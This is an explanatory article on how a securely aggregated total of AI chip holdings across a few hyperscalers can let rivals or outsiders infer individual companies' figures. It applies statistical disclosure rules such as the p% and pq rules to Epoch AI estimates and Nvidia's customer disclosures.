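# What combined compute figures reveal when only a few cloud providers contribute

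## Why a total can reveal a company's figure although the inputs stay hidden

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips in large data centers. The computing power of these chips is known as "compute". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of it, and the industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest data-center fleets. Some proposals for governing AI depend on knowing how much compute exists, but these companies have reasons to keep their own figures private.

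When only three, four or five companies contribute to a total, someone who has the total and knows a little about the market may be able to work out one company's figure. A regulator or an industry body could ask each hyperscaler to enter its figure into a cryptographic protocol that adds the figures up without showing them to anyone, but this risk would remain because the protocol still reveals the total.

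Suppose there are only two contributors, A with 6 million H100-equivalents and B with 4 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that lets one add up chips of different makes.) They run the strongest protocol available, which reveals only the total of 10 million. A subtracts its own 6 million and learns B's figure exactly, and B can work out A's figure the same way. Neither has to break any encryption, and a better protocol wouldn't help, because each company uses only the total and its own figure.

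Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, give the same example with salaries. If two people securely compute their average pay, each can double the average, take away their own salary and have the other's. (As long as everyone knows how many contributors there are, an average and a total carry the same information.)

### What the cryptography protects

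A and B had complete input privacy because nothing about their figures leaked while the computation ran. But they had no output privacy, which would require that nobody could deduce an input too closely from the published result. Providing input privacy does not limit what people can deduce from that result.

Secure aggregation is cryptography that computes a total without showing anyone the separate inputs. The protocol replaces an honest accountant who would collect sealed figures, announce the sum and forget the rest, so nobody has to trust one. Under the standard definition of security, as Baccarini and colleagues explain it, a participant may learn only the output and anything that follows from combining it with the participant's own input. The definition therefore allows a participant to subtract its own figure from the total. Cryptographers usually assume that the data owners examined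 the function beforehand and agreed that its output would not reveal too much. Baccarini and colleagues point out that the tools for judging this are still limited.

The same problem arises without cryptography. A statistics office that collects the figures on paper, adds them and publishes the total also faces the question of what a reader can infer from it.

### What a rival can work out when there are more than two

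With three or more contributors, subtraction alone no longer finishes the job. Call the company whose figure somebody wants the target, and call a contributor who uses its own figure to get at it an insider. The insider then has this:

target's figure = total − insider's own figure − everybody else's figures

The insider knows the first two terms on the right exactly. Whatever error it makes about the third passes over, chip for chip, to its estimate of the target. Say the total is 18 million, the insider has 6 million, and the insider believes that the contributors other than itself and the target have 4 million between them, give or take 400,000. Then the target has 8 million, give or take the same 400,000. A 10 percent uncertainty about some smaller companies has turned into a 5 percent uncertainty about a large one. (Statistical offices have a test for this, the p% rule, which treats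 a total as unsafe if the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest to within p percent.)

Disclosure is approximate when a contributor has to estimate the other companies' figures before it can work out a rival's from the total. It is exact when there are only two contributors, because each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. It can also be exact in a larger group. If four of five companies share their figures with each other, they can calculate the fifth's. A company can even expose its rivals to each other by accident. If one of three contributors announces its own capacity, each of the other two can subtract that number and its own from the total to get the remaining figure.

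An outsider, meaning anyone who sees the total without having contributed to it, has no private figure to subtract, so they have to estimate one more company's figure than a contributor would. This usually makes their answer less accurate. But some outsiders are well informed. Nvidia would contribute nothing to a total of hyperscaler compute, and it presumably knows better than most of the contributors how many of its chips each of them has bought.

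Auxiliary knowledge is whatever a party knows about the contributors from outside the computation. It makes one company's figure easier to infer from the total because it reduces the error in estimates of everyone else's figures. Much of this knowledge is public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates each hyperscaler's purchases of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and the buyers' capital spending.

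How much this matters becomes clear from a calculation that leaves it out. Baccarini and colleagues measure approximate disclosure by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty that an attacker has about the target's figure. Their attacker knows the statistical distribution from which all the salaries come and nothing about any particular person. They show that the attacker's own salary makes no difference to what the attacker learns, since the attacker simply takes it off the total. Protection comes from the "spectators", the contributors who are neither attacker nor target. If the inputs are independent draws from one normal distribution and there are *n* spectators, then learning the total costs the target

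½ log₂(1 + 1/*n*) bits.

With one spectator, the total reveals half a bit about the target's figure, which shrinks the attacker's margin of error by 29 percent. Five hyperscalers would leave three spectators after excluding an insider and the target. The total would then reveal about 0.2 bits, and the margin of error would shrink by only 13 percent.

This sounds reassuring, and for salaries it probably is. A rival hyperscaler is in a different position. Suppose, before any total appears, that its estimate of the target has a standard deviation of 20 units and its estimate of the three spectators combined has a standard deviation of 5, with independent and normally distributed errors. The total ties the two together, and the usual formula for combining estimates gives a new standard deviation for the target of

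(20 × 5) / √(20² + 5²) ≈ 4.9.

The margin of error has shrunk by three quarters, even though the five contributors and the cryptography are the same. So we can't judge how safe a total is from the number of contributors without also considering how much the rivals already know about each other. The organisers of the Boston pay surveys that prompted Baccarini and colleagues' study recommended at least five contributors, which is sensible for people who don't know one another's pay. The same number seems unlikely to protect companies that analysts follow every quarter.

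Repeated totals reveal more because of differencing, which means subtracting one published total from another to isolate what changed between them. Baccarini and colleagues analyzed two computations over overlapping groups and found that the target loses more privacy than it would from a single computation, even when it takes part in only one of the two.

A regulator could also publish a threshold bit instead of a total, which is a yes-or-no answer to whether the total has reached a set level. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof hardware for AI chips that would support similar answers. A small processor next to each chip would certify what the chip had done, and the processors would combine their claims into a statement such as that a model took less than X FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, without disclosing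 the exact value. The paper's example concerns the training of one model, but a regulator could ask the same kind of question about a combined fleet. An insider with 6 million H100-equivalents that learns the total is below 20 million can work out that the others have less than 14 million between them, which it may well have known already. But several answers at different levels would narrow the range in which the total could lie.

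### Why anyone would want the figure, and why a company would guard its own

The clearest reason for wanting a combined figure comes from work on international agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how governments could check that nobody is carrying out a training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above an agreed size. They use size as a rough proxy for danger, and expect it to become a worse one as algorithms improve. Because the stakes are high enough to give governments a motive to cheat, Scher and Thiergart think each government will want evidence about the others' behaviour and shouldn't have to rely on goodwill.

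One of the methods that they discuss is "compute accounting". The operator of a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have been doing. A verifier then checks the registry, for instance by re-running some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Finally the operator argues that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.) In outline:

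unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified chip-hours

and the operator is in the clear if the result is smaller than what a forbidden run would need.

The first term on the right measures total capacity, and the rest of the sum is useless without it. Adding up across operators also helps with distributed training, which worries Scher and Thiergart. In distributed training, many separate clusters, perhaps of 5,000 chips each, work together on one large run. Imagine that a forbidden run takes 100 million chip-hours and that each of five operators has 30 million unexplained chip-hours. Each can truthfully show that it couldn't have done the run alone, but together they have 150 million, which is more than enough. A verifier could see this only from the combined figure, which secure aggregation could provide without revealing how the 150 million divides among the five.

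Scher and Thiergart mainly have governments in mind, although they say their mechanisms could also serve the domestic regulation of companies. They rate a simple registry, in which operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are, as highly feasible within a year. A regulator with such a registry already has every company's figure and needs no cryptography to add them up. The output problem would arise only if the regulator published the total or shared it with another government or the industry. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop a company from entering a false number. If anything, it makes false numbers harder to spot, so somebody still has to verify each input by other means.

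The reason for hiding the inputs is distrust. Petrie and colleagues argue that current ways of verifying AI development would require so much openness that they could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rival states. They also think it would be extremely difficult to find or create an inspector that all the major powers would trust to see everything and report only its conclusions. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures, the code that runs on AI chips could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

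A company's total number of chips is much less sensitive than its code, but it still has commercial value. A competitor who knew the total could judge how large a model the company can train and how much capacity it has left to rent out, and a chip supplier could judge how badly the company needs the next delivery. Growth from one quarter to the next would be even more useful, since it shows how fast the company is building.

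Secure aggregation of hyperscalers' compute figures is still only a proposal. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the verification approaches they survey need years of research and development before anyone could use them. Evidence about how much a combined compute figure would reveal therefore has to come from published totals in comparable cases with a few large contributors, and from calculations using market estimates.

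### How few contributors there would be

The risk that a total will reveal a company's figure matters in practice because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* ranks Google first among the five.

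The 71 percent is an estimate. Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner of AI chips. Epoch AI also converts between chips by their highest rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast low-precision format, but real performance depends on the task. If the estimate were off by a few points either way, there would still be just as few large owners.

Cloud services are also concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Their combined share of public cloud, which excludes privately hosted systems, was 67 percent. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's figures for the third quarter, when the market had grown to $168 billion.

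| Share of cloud infrastructure spending | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

The first row appears to add up to 62 because of rounding. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the combined share rising from 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 63 percent two years later, and the latest quarter brings it back to where it started. Newer companies are gaining share. Haranas lists SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, at 3 percent, and Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave at 2 percent each.

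Spending on cloud services is a poor proxy for compute. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI chips but doesn't appear in Haranas's ranking, and Google uses many of its chips for its own products. Still, someone trying to work out individual companies' figures from a total can use even a rough guide to relative size as auxiliary knowledge, and Synergy publishes a new one every quarter.

The newcomers would protect the large companies less than one might expect from their number. A contributor protects the others in proportion to the number of chips by which rivals might misjudge its size. CoreWeave is small, so a rival's error about it can hardly be large next to Amazon's figure. The companies big enough to offer much protection are the same few that analysts watch most closely.

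## One total over the five largest owners of AI chips

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are detailed enough to work out how well the five hyperscalers would hide one another in a single total. Suppose that they had used secure aggregation to add up the AI chips they owned at that date, and that a regulator had published the sum. In millions of H100-equivalents, they would have entered roughly these figures:

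| Company | Compute owned | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5.0 | 35% |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 24% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 18% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 16% |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 7% |
| Total | 14.2 | 100% |

All five figures come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article about Epoch AI's data. It gives Microsoft "just under 3.5 million" and Oracle "just over 1 million", so the 3.4 and 1.05 in the table are approximate. The figures are consistent with Epoch AI's own publications. Epoch AI puts Google at around 5 million, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 2.3 million for Meta and about 20 million for the whole world. The five companies' 71 percent share of 20 million would be 14.2 million.

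The individual figures have wide margins of error because Epoch AI has to divide Nvidia's combined figure for its largest customers among them. Google's total also depends on its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself. Epoch AI estimates these at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Oracle's figure is less certain than the others because few analysts cover its purchases, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Microsoft and Meta also design some chips, which Epoch AI leaves out because there are far fewer of them.

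Chip ownership is also only a proxy for compute use. Epoch AI counts a rented chip for the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership data. Yet OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), slightly more than the 1.6 million used by Google DeepMind. Chips also take weeks or months to install. Assuming installation takes a quarter of a year, Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running instead of 5 million. A regulator would have to tell the companies which chips to count. Otherwise Meta might include chips that it rents from Google, and the total would count them twice.

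Finally, these numbers are a year old. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The percentages below, however, depend only on the companies' sizes relative to each other, so they would stay the same if all five had tripled.

### The rules that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have standard rules for totals over a few contributors, such as the turnover of the four mining companies in a region. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, give national statistical offices technical guidance on them. Their chapter *Magnitude tabular data* lists the most common rules for deciding whether a total is safe to publish. Write *X* for the total and *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on for the contributions, from the largest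 to the smallest. Then a total is unsafe

- under a minimum-participant rule, if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three;
- under an (*n*,*k*)-dominance rule, if the *n* largest contributors make up more than *k* percent of it: *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) *X*;
- under the p% rule, if what remains after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than *p* percent of the largest: *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) *x*₁.

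A minimum-participant rule is only meant to prevent exact disclosure, while the dominance and p% rules also deal with approximate disclosure. For example, a region might have one big mining company with 99 percent of the turnover and 50 tiny ones with the rest. The total has enough contributors to pass a minimum-participant rule, but it is almost the same as the big company's turnover.

The p% rule is based on a calculation that a contributor could make. Microsoft can subtract its own 3.4 million chips from the total of 14.2 million and get 10.8 million. Google can't own more than that, since the remainder also includes the chips that Amazon, Meta and Oracle own. Those three own 5.8 million, so the estimate is too high by 116 percent of Google's true figure. The p% rule is a test of whether this error is at least *p* percent.

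Why check only Microsoft's estimate of Google, when there are twenty pairs of insider and target? Call the insider's figure *x*ⱼ and the target's *x*ᵢ. The insider's upper estimate is *X* − *x*ⱼ, and as a fraction of the target's figure its error is

(*X* − *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) / *x*ᵢ = (*X* − *x*ⱼ) / *x*ᵢ − 1.

The overestimate shrinks as the insider or the target gets bigger. The closest estimate is therefore the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest. The two overestimate each other by the same number of chips, but that number is a smaller fraction of the larger company's total. Google's estimate of Microsoft is also 5.8 million chips too high, but that is 171 percent of Microsoft's figure. An outsider, with nothing to subtract, would overestimate Google by 9.2 million, or 184 percent. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, gives the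 general result that if the largest contributor is safe from the second-largest, then every contributor is safe from every other and from outsiders.

| Target | Best-placed insider | Owned by everyone else (millions) | Error of the insider's upper estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Microsoft | 5.8 | 116% |
| Microsoft | Google | 5.8 | 171% |
| Amazon | Google | 6.7 | 268% |
| Meta | Google | 6.95 | 309% |
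| Oracle | Google | 8.15 | 776% |

Unequal sizes therefore make the small companies' figures harder to estimate and the large companies' figures easier. If all five were the same size, the best-placed insider's estimate of any other company would be off by 300 percent. For any number of equal companies, the error is 100 percent for each contributor other than the insider and the target. The 116 percent error in estimating Google's figure is therefore what an insider would face in a group of just over three equal companies.

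Statistical offices often keep their value of *p* secret, so this example uses 15. The total over all five hyperscalers passes the p% rule because its error is 116 percent, and the rule requires at least 15. A total over only Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be 10.9 million. It would also pass, because Microsoft's upper estimate of Google would be too high by Amazon's 2.5 million, which is 50 percent of Google's figure. Both totals also meet the usual minimum of three contributors.

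### Why the share of the largest company is a poor test

Some offices combine a minimum number of contributors with a (1,*k*)-dominance rule, which is based only on the largest contributor's share. In *Magnitude tabular data*, Hundepool and colleagues call this combination inadequate because it ignores what the second-largest contributor knows. In their example, a total of 100,000 includes two largest contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The total is safe under a (1,90) rule because the largest contribution is only half of it. But the second-largest contributor can subtract its own 49,000 and get an upper estimate of 51,000 for the largest contribution, which is only 2 percent too high.

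The same thing could happen with AI chips. The AI developer xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a regulator published a total for Google, Microsoft and xAI, it would be 8.95 million. The total would have three contributors, and Google's share would be 56 percent, far below 90. But Microsoft could subtract its own chips from the total to estimate Google's, without knowing anything about xAI. The estimate would be too high by only xAI's 550,000, or 11 percent, so the total would fail the p% rule at 15.

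A (2,*k*) rule does take the second-largest contributor into account. It differs from the p% rule only in what it compares the error with. Under the (2,*k*) rule, the remainder after subtracting the two largest must be at least 100 − *k* percent of the total, and under the p% rule it must be at least *p* percent of the largest contribution. The chapter matches the two by setting

*k* = 100 × 100/(100 + *p*),

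which gives a *k* of about 87 for a *p* of 15. Every total that is safe under the matching (2,*k*) rule is then safe under the p% rule, but the reverse isn't true. With a *p* of 10 and a *k* of 90.9, take a total of 110,000 with largest contributions of 52,000 and 50,000. The second-largest contributor overestimates the largest by 15.4 percent, which is safe under the p% rule. The two together have 102,000, however, which is above the (2,*k*) limit of 100,000. Hundepool and colleagues see this as overprotection and recommend the p% rule, since the error relative to the target's own figure is what matters to the target.

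Google and Microsoft together hold 59 percent of the five-company total and 77 percent of the total for just Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Both shares are below 87 percent, so the choice of total makes no difference for the hyperscalers.

### What changes when Microsoft can estimate the others

The 116 percent error overstates the protection, because it is calculated as if Microsoft had no idea how many chips Amazon, Meta and Oracle own. Microsoft can find rough estimates on Epoch AI's website. The pq rule extends the p% rule to cover this kind of auxiliary knowledge, treating the insider as able to estimate the smaller contributors' figures to within *q* percent.

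O'Malley and Ernst (2007), in *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions*, derive the rule from the insider's usual subtraction. Let *R* be what everyone apart from the two largest contributors has between them. If the second-largest contributor can estimate *R* to within *q* percent, it gets *x*₁ with an error, in either direction, of at most (*q*/100) *R*. The total is unsafe if this is less than *p* percent of *x*₁, or in other words if

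*R* < (*p*/*q*) *x*₁.

With a *q* of 100 this is the ordinary p% rule.

Now suppose that Microsoft can estimate the combined fleet of Amazon, Meta and Oracle to within 10 percent, which puts it between 5.22 and 6.38 million. Microsoft knows that Google and those three have 10.8 million in total, so Google must have between 4.42 and 5.58 million. The error falls from 116 percent to about 12 percent in either direction.

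| Contributors | Error without auxiliary knowledge | Others known to within 20% | Others known to within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 116% | 23% | 12% |
| All except Oracle | 95% | 19% | 10% |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon | 50% | 10% | 5% |

With the illustrative *p* of 15, the three-company total is unsafe in both of the last two columns. The five-company total is safe if Microsoft knows the others to within 20 percent, but unsafe if it knows them to within 10 percent. The threshold is about 13 percent, because 13 percent of the others' 5.8 million is about 0.75 million, which is 15 percent of Google's 5 million. For the three-company total, the threshold is 30 percent, so Microsoft would need only a very rough idea of Amazon's fleet to estimate Google's to within 15 percent.

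The 10 percent case is complicated because O'Malley and Ernst require *p* to be smaller than *q*, and Cox wants it much smaller. If every company already knew every other company's figure to within 10 percent, a rule that keeps estimates from getting closer than 15 percent would have little point, because such estimates would exist before anyone published a total. A *q* of 10 with a *p* of 15 makes sense only if Microsoft knows the other three's combined fleet better than it knows Google's.

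This is plausible for two reasons. Most of Google's compute is in its own TPUs, while Epoch AI attributes most of the other hyperscalers' compute to Nvidia, whose sales are easier to follow. A combined fleet is also easier to estimate than a single one, since an overestimate of Meta can offset an underestimate of Oracle. But Epoch AI points out that its uncertainty about different companies may be correlated, because the estimates all depend on Nvidia's total chip sales. If that sales figure is too high, the estimates for Amazon, Meta and Oracle are probably all too high.

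But if Microsoft does know every company's compute to within 10 percent, including Google's, the five-company total would give it an estimate of Google's compute that is good to within 12 percent, slightly worse than the one it had. Combining the two estimates would perhaps help only a little. The three-company total would halve Microsoft's error to 5 percent. So a total can fail the pq rule and still reveal little, if the figure the rule is meant to protect was never really secret. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million wide. With the five-company total and a *q* of 10, Microsoft's range for all of Google's compute would be about 1.2 million wide. With the three-company total it would be 0.5 million wide, a much bigger improvement on the public estimate.

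Google could also make a borderline total publishable by agreeing to take the risk, which statistical offices call granting a waiver. In *Magnitude tabular data*, the test then applies to the largest contributor that hasn't agreed, which would be Microsoft, with Google as the insider. If Google knows the other three companies' figures to within 10 percent, it can estimate Microsoft's to within 17 percent, so the five-company total would become safe at a *p* of 15. The three-company total would remain unsafe even at a *q* of 20, because Google could estimate Microsoft's figure to within 14.7 percent, just under the limit.

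A waiver doesn't mean that Google reveals its own figure. If Google did, its rivals could more easily work out each other's figures. Amazon, for example, would need to estimate only Meta's and Oracle's figures to get Microsoft's from the total. If it knew those two to within 10 percent, its error about Microsoft would also be about 10 percent.

### Whether to ask for more than three contributors

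Requiring at least three contributors rules out the two-company case, in which each company can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. Higher minimums seem like an obvious way to be more careful, and they also appear in competition law and energy data. *Implementing Multiple Evaluation Techniques in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data*, by Sukasih, Jang and Czajka, reports that US federal agencies use minimums of 3, 4, 5 or 10, and that some don't disclose theirs.

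In *Magnitude tabular data*, Hundepool and colleagues argue that a minimum above three normally doesn't make much sense. A higher minimum guards against contributors who pool their figures. A minimum of five, for instance, protects a target against three others who share what they know, or against a financial adviser who works for all three. But an office usually can't tell how large the pool is. They imagine a total with 100 contributors, of which 99 are on the stock market and have to publish the figures that go into it. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to get the last company's. To prevent this with a minimum count, the office would have to treat every total with fewer than 101 contributors as unsafe, which would be absurd.

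The hyperscalers are a milder version of this example. All five are publicly traded, but they publish their capital spending and not their chip counts. So the public knows something about all five figures, rather than knowing 99 exactly and one not at all. *q* can reflect this partial knowledge, but a minimum count can't.

A higher minimum would have helped here, because a minimum of five would have blocked the three-company total, which reveals more than the five-company one. It would have worked because Meta and Oracle are large enough to add 3.3 million H100-equivalents that Microsoft would have to estimate. If the regulator had instead added two companies the size of xAI to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, there would still be five contributors, but the three smallest would have only 3.6 million between them. If Microsoft knew that amount to within 20 percent, its error about Google would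 be 14 percent, which fails at a *p* of 15. With the real five, the same assumption gives an error of 23 percent. A company can also satisfy a minimum count on paper by reporting through several subsidiaries or joint ventures, so an office has to group everything that belongs to one company before it applies any of these rules.

Pooling may deserve more attention with five contributors than with a hundred. If Microsoft and Amazon shared their figures, they would only have to estimate Meta's and Oracle's to work out Google's. Knowing those two to within 20 percent would cut their error on Google's figure from 23 percent to 13. The p% and pq rules have versions for such coalitions, which subtract the figures of all the colluding companies. O'Malley and Ernst warn that applying these versions to every possible coalition would block too many totals, often because of alliances that nobody would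 form. They prefer to group each company's units together and assume that separate companies don't collude, though they admit this is imperfect.

### Whether keeping the rule secret helps

*Magnitude tabular data* calls it "absolutely essential" to keep the parameters of a dominance or p% rule confidential. Sukasih and colleagues report similar guidance for US federal agencies. This secrecy is awkward for a regulator that wants five companies to trust its procedure.

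Cox gives the clearest reason, which concerns tables with blanks. A statistical office usually leaves unsafe figures out of a table, along with enough safe ones that nobody can recover the unsafe ones by subtraction. Readers can still use the row and column totals to calculate a range for each missing figure. For an unsafe figure, the office must make sure that this range extends at least *p* percent below and above the true value. Suppose the range for a single company's unsafe figure is 80 to 130. Readers who know that *p* is 20 can conclude that the true value is at least 80/0.8 = 100 and at most 130/1.2, or about 108, which narrows the range's width from 50 to about 8.

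Even there, *p* is hard to keep secret. Each such range also puts an upper limit on *p*, which is 24 percent in this example, and Cox notes that the lowest upper limit from a large census could be very precise. Readers can find a lower limit by testing which values of *p* would have led the office to leave out the figures it did.

Knowing the rule could help an insider even when the regulator publishes only a single total over five companies, with no withheld figures to work out. Suppose the regulator announces that it uses a *p* of 15 and a *q* of 20. When it publishes the total, Microsoft learns that the total passed, so the other three must have at least 0.75 times as much as Google. Google and the other three have 10.8 million between them, so Google can have at most 10.8/1.75, or about 6.2 million. Without the rule or any auxiliary knowledge, Microsoft could only have concluded that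 Google had at most 10.8 million.

That is a big difference, but only for a company that hasn't estimated its competitors' holdings. If Microsoft can already estimate the other three owners to within 20 percent, it can subtract from the total to get the same upper limit of about 6.2 million for Google, and a lower limit as well, without using the regulator's choice of *p*. Keeping *p* secret would therefore protect Google mainly from the least informed contributors.

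The companies could also infer much about the rule from which totals the regulator publishes. If the regulator published the five-company total but refused to publish the three-company one, anyone with rough market figures could work out that the ratio of *p* to *q* is between 0.5 and 1.16. Further decisions would narrow that range.

A statistical office can apply the p% rule because it sees everybody's figures. With secure aggregation, the protocol would have to run the test itself and release the total only if it passes. The companies would presumably want to inspect the program before entering their figures, and they would see *p* in it. The regulator could enter *p* as a hidden input, but it would then be asking each company to accept an undisclosed level of protection.

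It seems better to publish *p*, which is a policy choice about how close an estimate may get, and to account for the resulting leak when setting it. The value of *q* is harder to determine because it depends on how well the companies know each other, which they can judge better than the regulator can. The regulator can keep its assumption about *q* secret, but that doesn't change the real value. O'Malley and Ernst write that for most applications *q* is "neither consistent nor measurable". For the five-company total, the decision depends on whether *q* is above or below 13 percent.

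## Nvidia's combined customer figure and the estimates of each buyer

How closely the hyperscalers can estimate one another's fleets depends largely on Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia publishes how much of its data-center revenue comes from the hyperscalers as a group, but not what each of them buys. The group figure is a real total over almost the same five companies, and Epoch AI has split it into an estimate for each buyer using only public information.

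### From one group figure to five buyers

Until May 2026, Nvidia gave the group's share only as a rough percentage, in comments on its quarterly results, and it didn't always describe the same group. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta has no cloud division, so Epoch AI counts it only when Nvidia refers to "hyperscalers". Nvidia put cloud providers at roughly 45 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter ending in July 2024, and large cloud providers at about 50 percent in three of the next four quarters. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it put hyperscalers at slightly over 50 percent, and its chief financial officer said this meant the top five.

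Epoch AI used two sets of estimates to divide Nvidia's combined customer figure among individual buyers. Bloomberg's analysts estimated four companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many chips five companies bought in 2024. Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies' shares added up to 45 percent of revenue.

| Buyer | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue through 2024 | Epoch AI: the same for 2025 |
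| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | none | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

The two sources roughly agree about the proportions. They also agree about the level, but this means little because Epoch AI chose the 45 percent to be consistent with Bloomberg. For the four companies that both sources cover, Epoch AI averaged the shares and divided the averages by 0.88, since data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and hyperscalers presumably buy few gaming cards.

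These proportions might no longer have held in 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as the year before, so Epoch AI checked them against the buyers' capital spending (what they spend on buildings and equipment). If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11 percent, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seemed unlikely given how fast Meta was building AI data centers. A share of 13 or 14 percent gave a more plausible trend, and for Microsoft 21 percent still looked right. Epoch AI also estimated the shares from capital spending alone, which gave lower figures of 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. This method works poorly for Google and Amazon because both spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon also builds warehouses.

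Epoch AI then used Nvidia's group figure to constrain its estimates for each buyer. The 2024 shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37 percent. Oracle presumably had less than 8 percent, so the four had less than 45 percent, at least five percentage points below the roughly 50 percent Nvidia had reported for most of 2025. Epoch AI assigned part of that gap to Oracle, whose capital spending had roughly tripled in a year to $35 billion, and raised its estimates for Amazon and Google to about 9 percent each. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it scaled down the estimates for all five companies so that they added up to 53 percent.

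These are shares of revenue, and hyperscalers get more chips for their money. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, a dollar from a hyperscaler buys

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as a dollar at the average price. With *h* at one half, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, so Microsoft's 21 percent of revenue would be about 22 percent of the chips.

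Finally, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, running the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, including Nvidia's total sales and each buyer's share. The published estimate is the median of the results, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI uses wider input ranges where evidence is thin, such as for Oracle and for most companies before 2024. But the published range reflects only the kinds of error that Epoch AI built into the model. It would not account for a misreading of which companies a disclosure covers, for example, because every run would contain the same mistake.

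### Why a change in the group doesn't isolate Meta

Subtracting Nvidia's figure for four companies ("about 50 percent" in July 2025) from its figure for the same four plus Meta ("slightly over 50 percent" in January 2026) understates Meta's share, because the figures come from different quarters and other customers' purchases grew faster than the hyperscalers' in between. The difference is a few percent at most, which is too low to be consistent with Meta's capital spending.

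The change of group still helps, because each disclosure rules out some ways of dividing the revenue. Adding 13 percent for Meta to the four companies' 50 percent gives about 63 percent for all five in July 2025, so their combined share must have dropped by about ten points in six months. Epoch AI's estimates have to fit both quarters, but many different splits would fit, since a slightly higher figure for Meta can be offset by a slightly lower one for Oracle or Amazon.

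In May 2026, a month after Epoch AI wrote up its method, Nvidia began to publish exact dollar totals for a group called Hyperscale and recalculated them back to early 2024. It had a commercial reason. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Decouple Its Reputation From Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft*, chief executive Jensen Huang spent much of that month's earnings call arguing that Nvidia depends less on hyperscalers than people had thought. The new group includes the public clouds and "the world's largest consumer internet companies", which presumably means Meta as well. One can now subtract the old percentage from the new one for the same quarter:

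| Quarter ending | Nvidia's earlier statement | Hyperscale share, from the exact totals | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, roughly 45% | 40.4% | −5 |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 53.7% | +4 |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45.0% | −5 |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58.1% | +8 |

Meta can't have bought a negative number of chips, and rounding might explain only a point or two, so the old and new groups must differ by more than Meta. The cloud providers of July 2024 may have included smaller ones, because Nvidia didn't call them "large" that time. Nvidia also has to estimate who ends up with the chips it sells through server makers, and it may have revised those estimates.

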